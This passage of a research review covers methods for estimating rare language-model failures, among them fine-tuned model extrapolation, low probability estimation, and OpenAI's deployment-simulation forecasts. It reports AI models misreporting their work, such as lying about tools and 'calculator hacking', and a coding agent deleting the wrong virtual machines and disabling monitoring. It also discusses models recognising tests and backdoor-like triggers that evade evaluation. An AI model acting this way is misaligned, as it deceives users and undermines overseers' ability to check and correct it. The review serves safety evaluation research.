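They acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may fail in other settings. A simple case partly explains it. If compliance depended on a single choice between two tokens, the log-odds of complying would change linearly with α, so the log rate would also be nearly linear while the rate was low. But real responses involve many choices, and a model can fail in more than one way.

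Suppose the example above also includes a second kind of failure, whose rate is 0.1% at α = 0.40 and falls only tenfold by α = 1, the original model. At α = 0.55 its rate is less than 0.06%, far too small to notice beside the 3% from the first kind. At α = 1 its rate is one in 10,000, more than three times that of the first kind. The true total is then more than four times the forecast, and no measurement in the range of the fit would have revealed the error.

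### Checking the estimated rate

A follow-up, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026), tested whether this kind of extrapolation gives the right rate. It compared 41 estimates with independent direct measurements, and 37 were within a factor of three of the measured rate. The method worked for fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B at rates down to about one in 100,000, using up to about 1,000 judged responses.

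Their main example is a coding error. They fine-tuned the model to write code that compares two secret tokens in a way that always takes the same time, because a comparison that stops at the first difference can leak information about the secret. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test. A program detects failures by parsing the code, which avoids the mistakes a language model judge could make.

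ALE blends the models from before and after fine-tuning, extrapolating past the earlier model to reverse the effect of fine-tuning until failures are common. An initial scan measures how far the blended models' responses drift from the earlier model's. This shows roughly where the trend stops being linear, without judging any responses. All the judged responses then come from a single blend.

One blend is enough because the researchers get the slope from token probabilities. For each failed response, they calculate how quickly the probability of that exact text changes with α. The average of these rates estimates the slope of the log failure rate. In the main example, 1,024 responses from one blend, including 124 failures, provided both the starting rate and the slope.

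The same responses can also be used for importance sampling, which Reichherzer and colleagues compared with extrapolation. Importance sampling was more accurate for short expressions that could fail in only one way. For longer functions that could fail in several ways, it sometimes made large errors that extrapolation avoided. The same problem arose with proposal B in a real model, where the altered version did not always reproduce every kind of failure.

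These results are the best evidence so far that a less safe model can be used to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. But a coding error that a parser can recognize is much simpler than harmful advice. The researchers also attribute part of the close agreement in their opening example to luck.

### Sampling without a less safe model

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample every token from the original model but devote more of their sampling to promising beginnings. They pause a batch of responses partway through, group them by the model's internal representations, and generate about the same number of continuations from each group.

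The copies share their group's original weight. If 8 of 1,000 partial responses look dangerous, they represent 0.8% of the probability. Replacing them with 500 copies gives each copy a weight of 0.0016%, so the total remains 0.8%. The estimate is unbiased no matter how the researchers form the groups, but poor groups make it noisier. Liu and colleagues also point out that the same responses remain usable if the definition of the behavior changes, whereas a proposal model built for the old definition may miss the new behavior.

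Physicists have long studied rare events with Markov chains, sequences of random changes in which each step depends only on the current state. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply this method to text. They start with a response, cut it at some point, and let the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favoring responses that score higher on the property of interest. They repeat this with a stronger or weaker preference for high scores, then combine all the samples, using weights to recover the original probabilities.

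Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is hard to read. With a similar number of generated tokens, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than 4 million plain samples could. Some of the lowest estimates changed by nearly their full value when the chains ran twice as long. Dorman and colleagues think these estimates are probably the right order of magnitude, but they had no independent values to check them against.

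Yang and colleagues ran that comparison on a simpler event, whether a chosen token appears anywhere in a response. The Markov chain method was accurate for moderately rare tokens but found no occurrences when the true probability was below about one in 100,000. The method makes small changes to existing responses, so it can fail to reach a rare response that is very different from the common ones.

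Their own method trains a proposal model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They tested it on GPT-2 Small, using 60 tokens with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. With 128 responses per estimate after training, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Training took another 38,400 responses for each token. They could check the estimates because a token's probability can be calculated from the model's next-token probabilities even if the token never appears, but no similar shortcut exists for harmful advice.

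### Who can use these methods

Most of these methods require more access than a company normally gives to users of its models.

| Method | Access needed | What the tests checked |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights | Harmful answers, down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Token scores from two related models | Ranking of harmful requests, not their rates |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities from two related models | Coding failures, down to about 1 in 100,000 |
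| Yang and colleagues | Model weights | Chosen tokens, down to about 1 in a billion |
| Dorman and colleagues | Responses only | Readability and text probability, with no independent values for the rarest cases |

A developer has this access to its own models and often keeps earlier, less safe versions. An outside evaluator can use these methods on open models, but would need the developer's cooperation for a closed one. The Markov chain method doesn't require that cooperation as long as the evaluator can make the model continue a partial response. Liu and colleagues don't need a second model, but their grouping uses internal representations that closed services don't normally provide.

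Longer tasks are another obstacle. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. They give formulas for reasoning models and conversations, but for an agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens, the estimate would require multiplying one ratio per token, unless the original model takes over early. Logit Path Extrapolation does not require multiplying these ratios. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to whole conversations or automated attacks with a pass or fail result, but they tested it only on single requests.

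## Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs over a specified set of inputs

A behavior can be rare because few inputs trigger it, even if those inputs trigger it every time. Importance sampling over responses cannot measure this kind of rarity because it starts from a fixed query. Yang and colleagues fix the query to isolate the search for rare responses, and acknowledge that estimating deployment risk may also involve averaging over inputs.

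Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, take the opposite approach and let only the input vary. They call the problem low probability estimation. The evaluator specifies a model M, a probability distribution D over inputs, and a yes-or-no property C of the output, then estimates

P( C(M(x)) = yes ), for an input x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small for random sampling to produce an example. Wu and Hilton run the model at temperature zero, so each input has an elicitation probability of either 0 or 1, as in the lumpy model. The quantity they estimate is the mean elicitation probability μ, which determines aggregate risk.

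### A problem small enough to check

Wu and Hilton tested transformers, the standard design for language models, with only one, two or four layers. Models this small take little enough compute that the researchers could run them on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and compare their estimates with the true probabilities. They also tested for a simple property, whether the model's most probable next token is a chosen target token, which can be checked without a judge.

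The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long and came in eight kinds, including hexadecimal strings, English words and fragments of Python code. Apart from a few fixed tokens, the researchers drew each token independently, so an "English" input is a string of unrelated words. The probability of any input is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, which one of their methods requires.

Each combination of model and kind of input had up to 256 target tokens, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times. With that many runs, random sampling would miss a one-in-a-million token 94% of the time.

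### Searching for inputs that produce the token

Two of the four methods apply importance sampling to inputs instead of responses, drawing them from a distribution that favors the target token.

Gradient search (Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling) adjusts the token probabilities at each input position separately. It uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output, to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit. It then multiplies each token's original probability by e^(s/T), where s is the estimated rise and T controls the strength of the adjustment. It draws 256 inputs, updates its estimates of s, and repeats this 256 times.

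Changing the token probabilities at each position separately works badly when combinations of tokens matter, for example when the target appears only if the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, a random-walk search, can handle such cases. It starts with one input, repeatedly proposes replacing a single token, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that favors inputs with a high target logit. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for constructing jailbreaks.

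Both methods have to find at least one input that produces the token. If they find none, the estimate is zero.

### Reading the tail from the model's internals

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't require an input that produces the target token. They fit a distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary inputs, then calculate how often that distribution would produce the token.

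The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on each input. It treats these gaps as normally distributed and estimates the chance that the gap is zero or less.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition, or recombination for short, uses the final activation, a list of 512 numbers from which the model computes all its logits. The method splits each activation into a part along a direction that matters for the target token and a part containing everything else. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, so any first part could have occurred with any second part. Pairing them in every combination turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. With the first parts sorted, the method can count those activations without listing every pair.

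Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusually high, and each is high on one input in 10,000. If the parts are independent, the true probability is one in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain about 6.6 high values of each part, but almost certainly no input where both are high. Recombining the parts across inputs would produce about 43 pairs where both are high among 4.3 billion combinations, which gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million.

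The estimate assumes that the two parts are independent. The true probability would be one in 10,000 if they were always high on the same inputs, and zero if they were never high together. Wu and Hilton choose the split so that the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially in the tails. Recombination also has less advantage over random sampling when one part matters much more than the other, and none when a single part determines the result.

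### Search won the original comparison

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. With p for the true probability and q for the estimate, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the true and estimated probabilities. It is larger for underestimates, at 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. The loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest best estimate minimizes the expected loss.

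An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so the researchers replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring. They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss, leaving out the token under test each time. The table shows the average loss after this adjustment. The constant guess stands in for random sampling, which would return zero for most of the tokens.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
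| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombination | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gradient search | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat both forms of activation extrapolation on average, though there were exceptions. On Spanish text, recombination beat random-walk search for all three models. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors on a log scale. For the four-layer model, these correspond to typical errors of about a factor of 5 for random-walk search, 9 for recombination and 14 for the constant. The constant does this well because the true probabilities span only a factor of 10,000.

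Using many more samples improved recombination only up to a point, and it still performed worse than search. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption limited its performance.

### A new scoring rule reverses the ranking

Parulekar and Liu revisited this benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They mainly object that the adjustment before scoring uses the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. The adjustment also turns every estimate of zero into a reasonable guess, which hides the most common failure of the search methods.

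Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that made the public recombination code reject some valid solutions when choosing the direction for the split. They report that the fix improved the method. Wu and Hilton had mentioned minor bugs in the same routine but did not expect them to affect the results.

Their replacement score, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to q.

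The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor receive about the same penalty, and higher values penalize underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss.

Parulekar and Liu also propose a new estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, which breaks a very rare event into a series of fairly common ones.

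1. Record the final activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs, and fit a distribution with heavier tails than the normal.
2. Start with 2,000 activations and score each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
3. Keep roughly the top 40%, and copy them until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy through 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that would take its score below the cutoff.
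5. Repeat with higher cutoffs until the score reaches zero, where the target becomes the top token. Multiply together the shares that passed each cutoff.

If 40% pass each time, reaching a probability of one in 100 million takes about 20 rounds, because 0.4²⁰ is about 10⁻⁸.

The average losses at α = 1.5, with no adjustment to the estimates, put the search methods last.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
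|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Random-walk search | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Recombination | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |

At α = 2, recombination had the lowest loss for all three models. It tends to overestimate, which adds little to a loss that mainly penalizes underestimates. Its average loss on the one-layer model was 7.9, compared with 670 for multilevel splitting.

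The poor scores for search depend heavily on ε. With the ε used for the table, an estimate of zero for a token with a probability of one in 100,000 gives a loss of about 3,400, while a tenfold error gives a loss of about 3. Parulekar and Liu confirm that the search methods' losses fall steeply as ε grows. In practice, an evaluator whose search finds nothing would know that the search had failed and would not report a probability of zero. The new scoring probably penalizes these failures too much, although the original scoring penalized them too little.

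### A constant guess would have beaten every method

Parulekar and Liu did not include a constant guess among their baselines. Always answering one in ten million would be wrong by at most a factor of 100 for any token in the tested range. By their formula, its loss at α = 1.5 could not exceed 16.2, which is below the lowest average in the table (17.3 before rounding). If the true probabilities were evenly spread on a log scale, the constant's average loss would be about 4.6. At α = 2, the best method's loss on the one-layer model is 7.9, about three times that of Wu and Hilton's constant under nearly the same score.

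A developer would not know the range in advance, and a constant does not distinguish more likely tokens from less likely ones. Wu and Hilton's adjusted estimates beat their constant, so the raw estimates do contain some of that information. But neither paper shows that a developer could trust a raw estimate for a one-in-a-billion event.

Multilevel splitting also depends on the assumed shape of the tail. In a small test on hexadecimal inputs with 12 target tokens, the default heavy-tailed distribution gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 8% of the tokens. With a normal distribution, that share rose to 92%. The default distribution also treats the coordinates of the activation as independent, so it only relaxes the assumption behind recombination. And the random steps can reach activations that no real input would produce.

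The measured probabilities used as true values are uncertain too. A one-in-a-billion token should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable tokens, multilevel splitting no longer beat recombination consistently at α = 1.5. Its advantage was mostly on the rarer tokens, and each estimate took 300 to 400 times as long as one from recombination.

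### Why work on internals when search does better?

An output's probability can be easy to estimate even when it is practically impossible to find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but treating the codes as random gives each one a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

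The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, makes the broader case in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). Suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 10⁻⁴⁰, far too small to estimate by sampling. The post proposes following the distribution of activations through the network layer by layer, approximating it with a simpler one at each step. But an approximation that fits typical inputs well can leave out a feature that matters only in catastrophic cases, and the post describes choosing a better measure of fit as an open problem.

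Activation extrapolation also has a practical advantage. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the experiments, notes that both versions of the method could already handle inputs whose tokens are not independent. They need only samples, so a developer could in principle run them on real user queries.

The most ambitious proposal is to train a model to lower its own estimated probability of catastrophe. With a search method, this is adversarial training, in which developers find harmful inputs and train the model to respond safely to them. Training against an estimate from the model's internals could also penalize failures nobody has found. Wu and Hilton propose this but did not test it, and it could fail if training breaks the assumption behind the estimate. In the earlier example, suppose training makes each part high on only one input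 in 100,000, but makes both high on the same inputs. Recombination's estimate would fall from one in 100 million to one in ten billion, while the true probability would rise to one in 100,000.

Researchers hope to use these estimates to detect a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The Alignment Research Center argues that such a model would occasionally misjudge its situation, so its estimated probability of catastrophe should be higher than an honest model's. The estimate would only need to be accurate enough to distinguish the two models.

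### From single tokens to deception

These experiments are far from that goal. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one specific token could block it, but deception or help with a weapon involves many tokens and often several turns of conversation. In principle, the yes-or-no property can cover complex behavior. Wu and Hilton suggest giving the model's code to GPT-4, asking if it has bugs, and checking whether the answer is "YES". But the estimator would then have to track probabilities through every token of the code and through the second model.

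Scaling to larger models may be just as hard. In Wu and Hilton's results, recombination's advantage over a constant guess shrank from 0.8 in the one-layer model to less than 0.5 in the four-layer model. Parulekar and Liu used the same three models, so neither paper tests whether activation-based estimates work on a modern system.

Theoretical work has continued on simpler networks. *ARC progress update* (2025) describes the Alignment Research Center's shift to the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling. Parulekar and Liu report that Wilson Wu and colleagues achieved this in 2026, including for some rare events, but in wide, untrained networks with random weights.

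## OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations

OpenAI uses real conversations, whereas Wu and Hilton drew their inputs from artificial distributions. Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, has the new model write the next response, and counts how often that response shows misbehavior. After the release, it counts again in real use to check the forecast.

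Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation.

1. Remove identifying information from recent conversations with the earlier model, and pick user messages from them at random.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next response.
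4. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehavior, and add any to the list of behaviors to track.
5. Have a judge check every response for each behavior on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real conversations.

Each shortened conversation is one query, and the share of flagged responses estimates the mean elicitation probability, μ. The method does not forecast worst-query risk.

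### Twenty behaviors, three forecasts

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before answering. The researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each from conversations with the model before it. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the researchers publicly registered those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

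OpenAI tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. GPT-5 Thinking judged the responses. When checking for misaligned behavior, it could also read the candidate model's chain of thought, the reasoning the candidate writes before its answer.

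Because the same judge produces both the forecast and the outcome, its mistakes affect both in much the same way. If it wrongly flags 50 harmless responses in every 100,000, both rates rise by that amount and the forecast looks more accurate than it is. The comparison therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict its judge's counts, and it is less useful if the judge is unreliable.

### Typical errors were small, but so were the changes

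Half of the 60 forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the rate measured later, according to OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged responses per 100,000.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
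| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools had tripled, and the replay predicted almost all of the rise. Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The worst was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

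A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that every rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, this forecast has a median error of about 1.5, the same as the replay. Many rates had barely changed between the two models, so the earlier model's rates were hard to improve on as forecasts.

In its announcement, OpenAI emphasizes the behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The replay was closer than the old rate for 8 of these 11, compared with 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. But the size of the change is the error of the old-rate forecast, so the emphasized group includes only behaviors for which that forecast did badly. A developer also can't know before release which behaviors will be in the group. The replay is still useful because, unlike the old rate, it can warn of large changes.

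### What the registered test found

The researchers registered two main hypotheses, that the replay would forecast better than the old rates and better than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that provoked misbehavior from earlier models. To turn a model's results on these prompts into a forecast, they fitted a line for each kind of disallowed content to data from three earlier models.

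They scored a forecast rate p against K flagged responses out of N with

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where lower is better. They submitted the first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and submitted new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the baselines, both of which had favored the replay. The table shows how many behaviors the replay scored better on at each stage. The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if neither method were really better.

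| Version | Against the old rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, after release | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Replay forecasts were never clearly more accurate than the old rates, and the only forecasts made before release were not clearly more accurate than either baseline. Williams and colleagues caution against treating the corrected comparison with Challenging Prompts as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they published every stage, including a correction that weakened their result.

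The score also gives rare behaviors very little weight. If the true rate is r and the forecast is q, both small, the extra loss is about r × ln(r/q) − r + q. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts 70 times as often as it produced extremism, so a forecast that is off by the same factor adds 70 times as much loss for fabricated facts. A few common kinds of dishonesty therefore largely determined how the forecasts compared with the old rates.

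### Direction is easier to predict than the rate

The replay did better at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Across all tracked behaviors with changes that large, it was right 84% of the time.

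The 13 cases come from all three releases, but a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study, which had only four of them. If the 13 cases were independent, a 95% interval would run from 64% to almost 100%, but they were not, because rates tended to move together. Knowing only whether most of the large changes in each release were up or down would have been enough to get 10 of the 13 right. Three of the baseline's six misses were ties on extremism, where the challenging prompts had provoked no failures from any of the models.

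The direction of a change is easier to predict, partly because some errors cancel. OpenAI can replay the same conversations through both the old model and the new one. If replaying halves both models' rates, their ratio is still correct. For harassment, the simulated rate fell from 34.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 to 29.2 for GPT-5.2, while the real rate fell from 70.4 to 56.0. The simulated rates were only about half the real ones, but the direction was right and the percentage fall was nearly right. In its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI uses this kind of comparison to reduce the effect of unrealistic simulation.

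The other reason is that the direction of a change is easier to predict than the rate itself. For hate, the replay predicted that the rate would rise by two thirds between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but it more than tripled. The forecast counts as correct on direction even though the predicted rate was only about half the real one.

If cancellation were the main reason, a developer could get better forecasts by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates. On the 27 published comparisons for disallowed content, this correction leaves the typical error at about 1.65, the same as without it. Much of the error must therefore differ from one model to the next. The correction is also least reliable for the rarest behaviors, because a ratio of two small counts is noisy.

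### Most of the large errors came from the replay itself

A forecast can fail because the new model's users have different conversations, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have matched the real rates, apart from random variation.

The largest errors came mainly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they used different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. But the problem remained at the time of GPT-5.6. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5, the median error was still a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be random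 variation.

The real rate of a typical behavior varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. This variation comes from both users and OpenAI's changes to system prompts and other settings during a deployment. Williams and colleagues suggest forecasting from the most recent conversations, although their own forecasts drew on a longer period.

### Finding misbehavior that nobody had listed

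Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and it is the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in these ChatGPT deployments. Their automated search of the replayed responses would have found it before release, even though the older model's conversations contained no examples. The new model produced the behavior when it answered ordinary requests.

This result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the researchers already knew what the search should find. It was also an easy case, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior they tracked. The result doesn't show how well the search would find subtle or rare behaviors.

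### How often the model suspected a test

A replayed conversation has the typos, odd requests and half-finished thoughts of real use, so it gives a model fewer signs of a test. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to read each conversation and decide whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it, and for explicit statements that it was being tested for alignment. The June 2026 version of their paper gives the rates.

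| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning states that it is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The conventional tests included alignment tests, coding problems and a mathematics competition. They were easy to recognize from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In real use, the false alarms often came from people casually testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

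On all three measures, the replay was much closer to real use than to the conventional tests. But explicit statements about alignment tests appeared in about 54 of 299,000 real conversations and 21 of 300,000 replayed ones, a difference too large to be chance. A commenter on the forum post suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious and are more common in real use.

Similar averages also don't prove that a model cannot tell replay from real use, because the separate copy judged whether each conversation looked like a test, not whether it was a replay. GPT-5.2 is also no longer a current model. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentions being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, any forecast would be too optimistic.

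### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying a coding agent is harder because the agent runs commands, edits files and contacts other systems, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Those files and systems may have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore has a second language model make up the results of the agent's commands. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using its coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.4. The simulating model could look at four things:

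- the original conversation, including any tool failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run some commands for real
- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only versions of network services.

To check realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, where 50% would mean it could not tell the endings apart. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so the result depends partly on how good they made the judge. In the later GPT-5.6 test, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and chose the simulated ending 42% of the time.

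When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own work this way, the rates of misbehavior were roughly within the error bars of the real rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast more severe misbehavior than for GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring. It then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. In one case, the user had authorized deleting three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it deleted data on three others.

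This is the best sign so far that the forecasts carry over to agents, but it is weaker than the registered test on GPT-5.4. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees already using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI describes the agreement only in general terms. OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them, which shows that registered forecasts are useful only if the developer keeps the measurement stable long enough to check them.

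Judging an agent's behavior also depends on reading its reasoning. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra had about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. If the judge still relies on the chain of thought, some of the drop in flags could reflect misbehavior that it no longer detects.

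### What outsiders can learn from public chats

Outside evaluators cannot access ChatGPT's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

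Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, which is surprisingly good for data two or three years old. The average for recent private conversations was 1.75. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually don't know the old model's real rates either, so even a rough forecast is more informative to them than to OpenAI.

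Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the replayed conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use. But for the six behaviors most closely tied to agents and tools, including calculator hacking, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little of the long, tool-heavy work that newer models do.

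Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviors from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because the judge has to compare the model's response with its chain of thought to detect that behavior.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an automated alignment test from Anthropic, and the replay ranked these models in almost the same order as Petri did. Petri looks for serious failures such as deception and self-preservation, so the agreement could mean that ordinary chats also provide evidence about those failures. Sheahan and Carroll point out that common faults such as hallucination could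 instead be driving both rankings.

The judge might also favor OpenAI's models. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could share the same bias. Only the other companies can check whether WildChat predicts their models' real rates. WildChat may predict rates better for OpenAI's models because its conversations came from people using ChatGPT models.

### Nothing rarer than one in 200,000

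In its announcement, OpenAI writes that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The research paper gives no such limit, but the figure matches the sample size of about 200,000 conversations from each of the earlier models. A behavior that occurs once in 200,000 messages could easily be missing from such a sample, yet it would occur about 5,000 times in a billion responses.

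A behavior at the floor may show up in the sample, but too few times for an accurate forecast. The forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism rests on only two or three flagged responses. Getting the error down to about 10% would take 100 flagged responses, which in a sample of 200,000 means a rate of at least one in 2,000.

Finding a new kind of misbehavior takes more occurrences than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would catch any new behavior that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, the search of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out only new behaviors more common than about one in 35,000. With 200,000 conversations, the limit would be about one in 10,000.

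The method has this floor because it only counts failures in the sample and doesn't extrapolate to rarer ones. When the count is zero, it gives only the upper bound from the rule of three. The Gumbel-tail method could in principle forecast rarer failures, but it needs elicitation probabilities, which can't be measured from one regenerated response per conversation. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay more of the conversations likely to produce failures and then correct for the uneven sampling. This form of importance sampling over queries would still miss any failure that no old conversation can trigger.

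### One response, and the previous model's users

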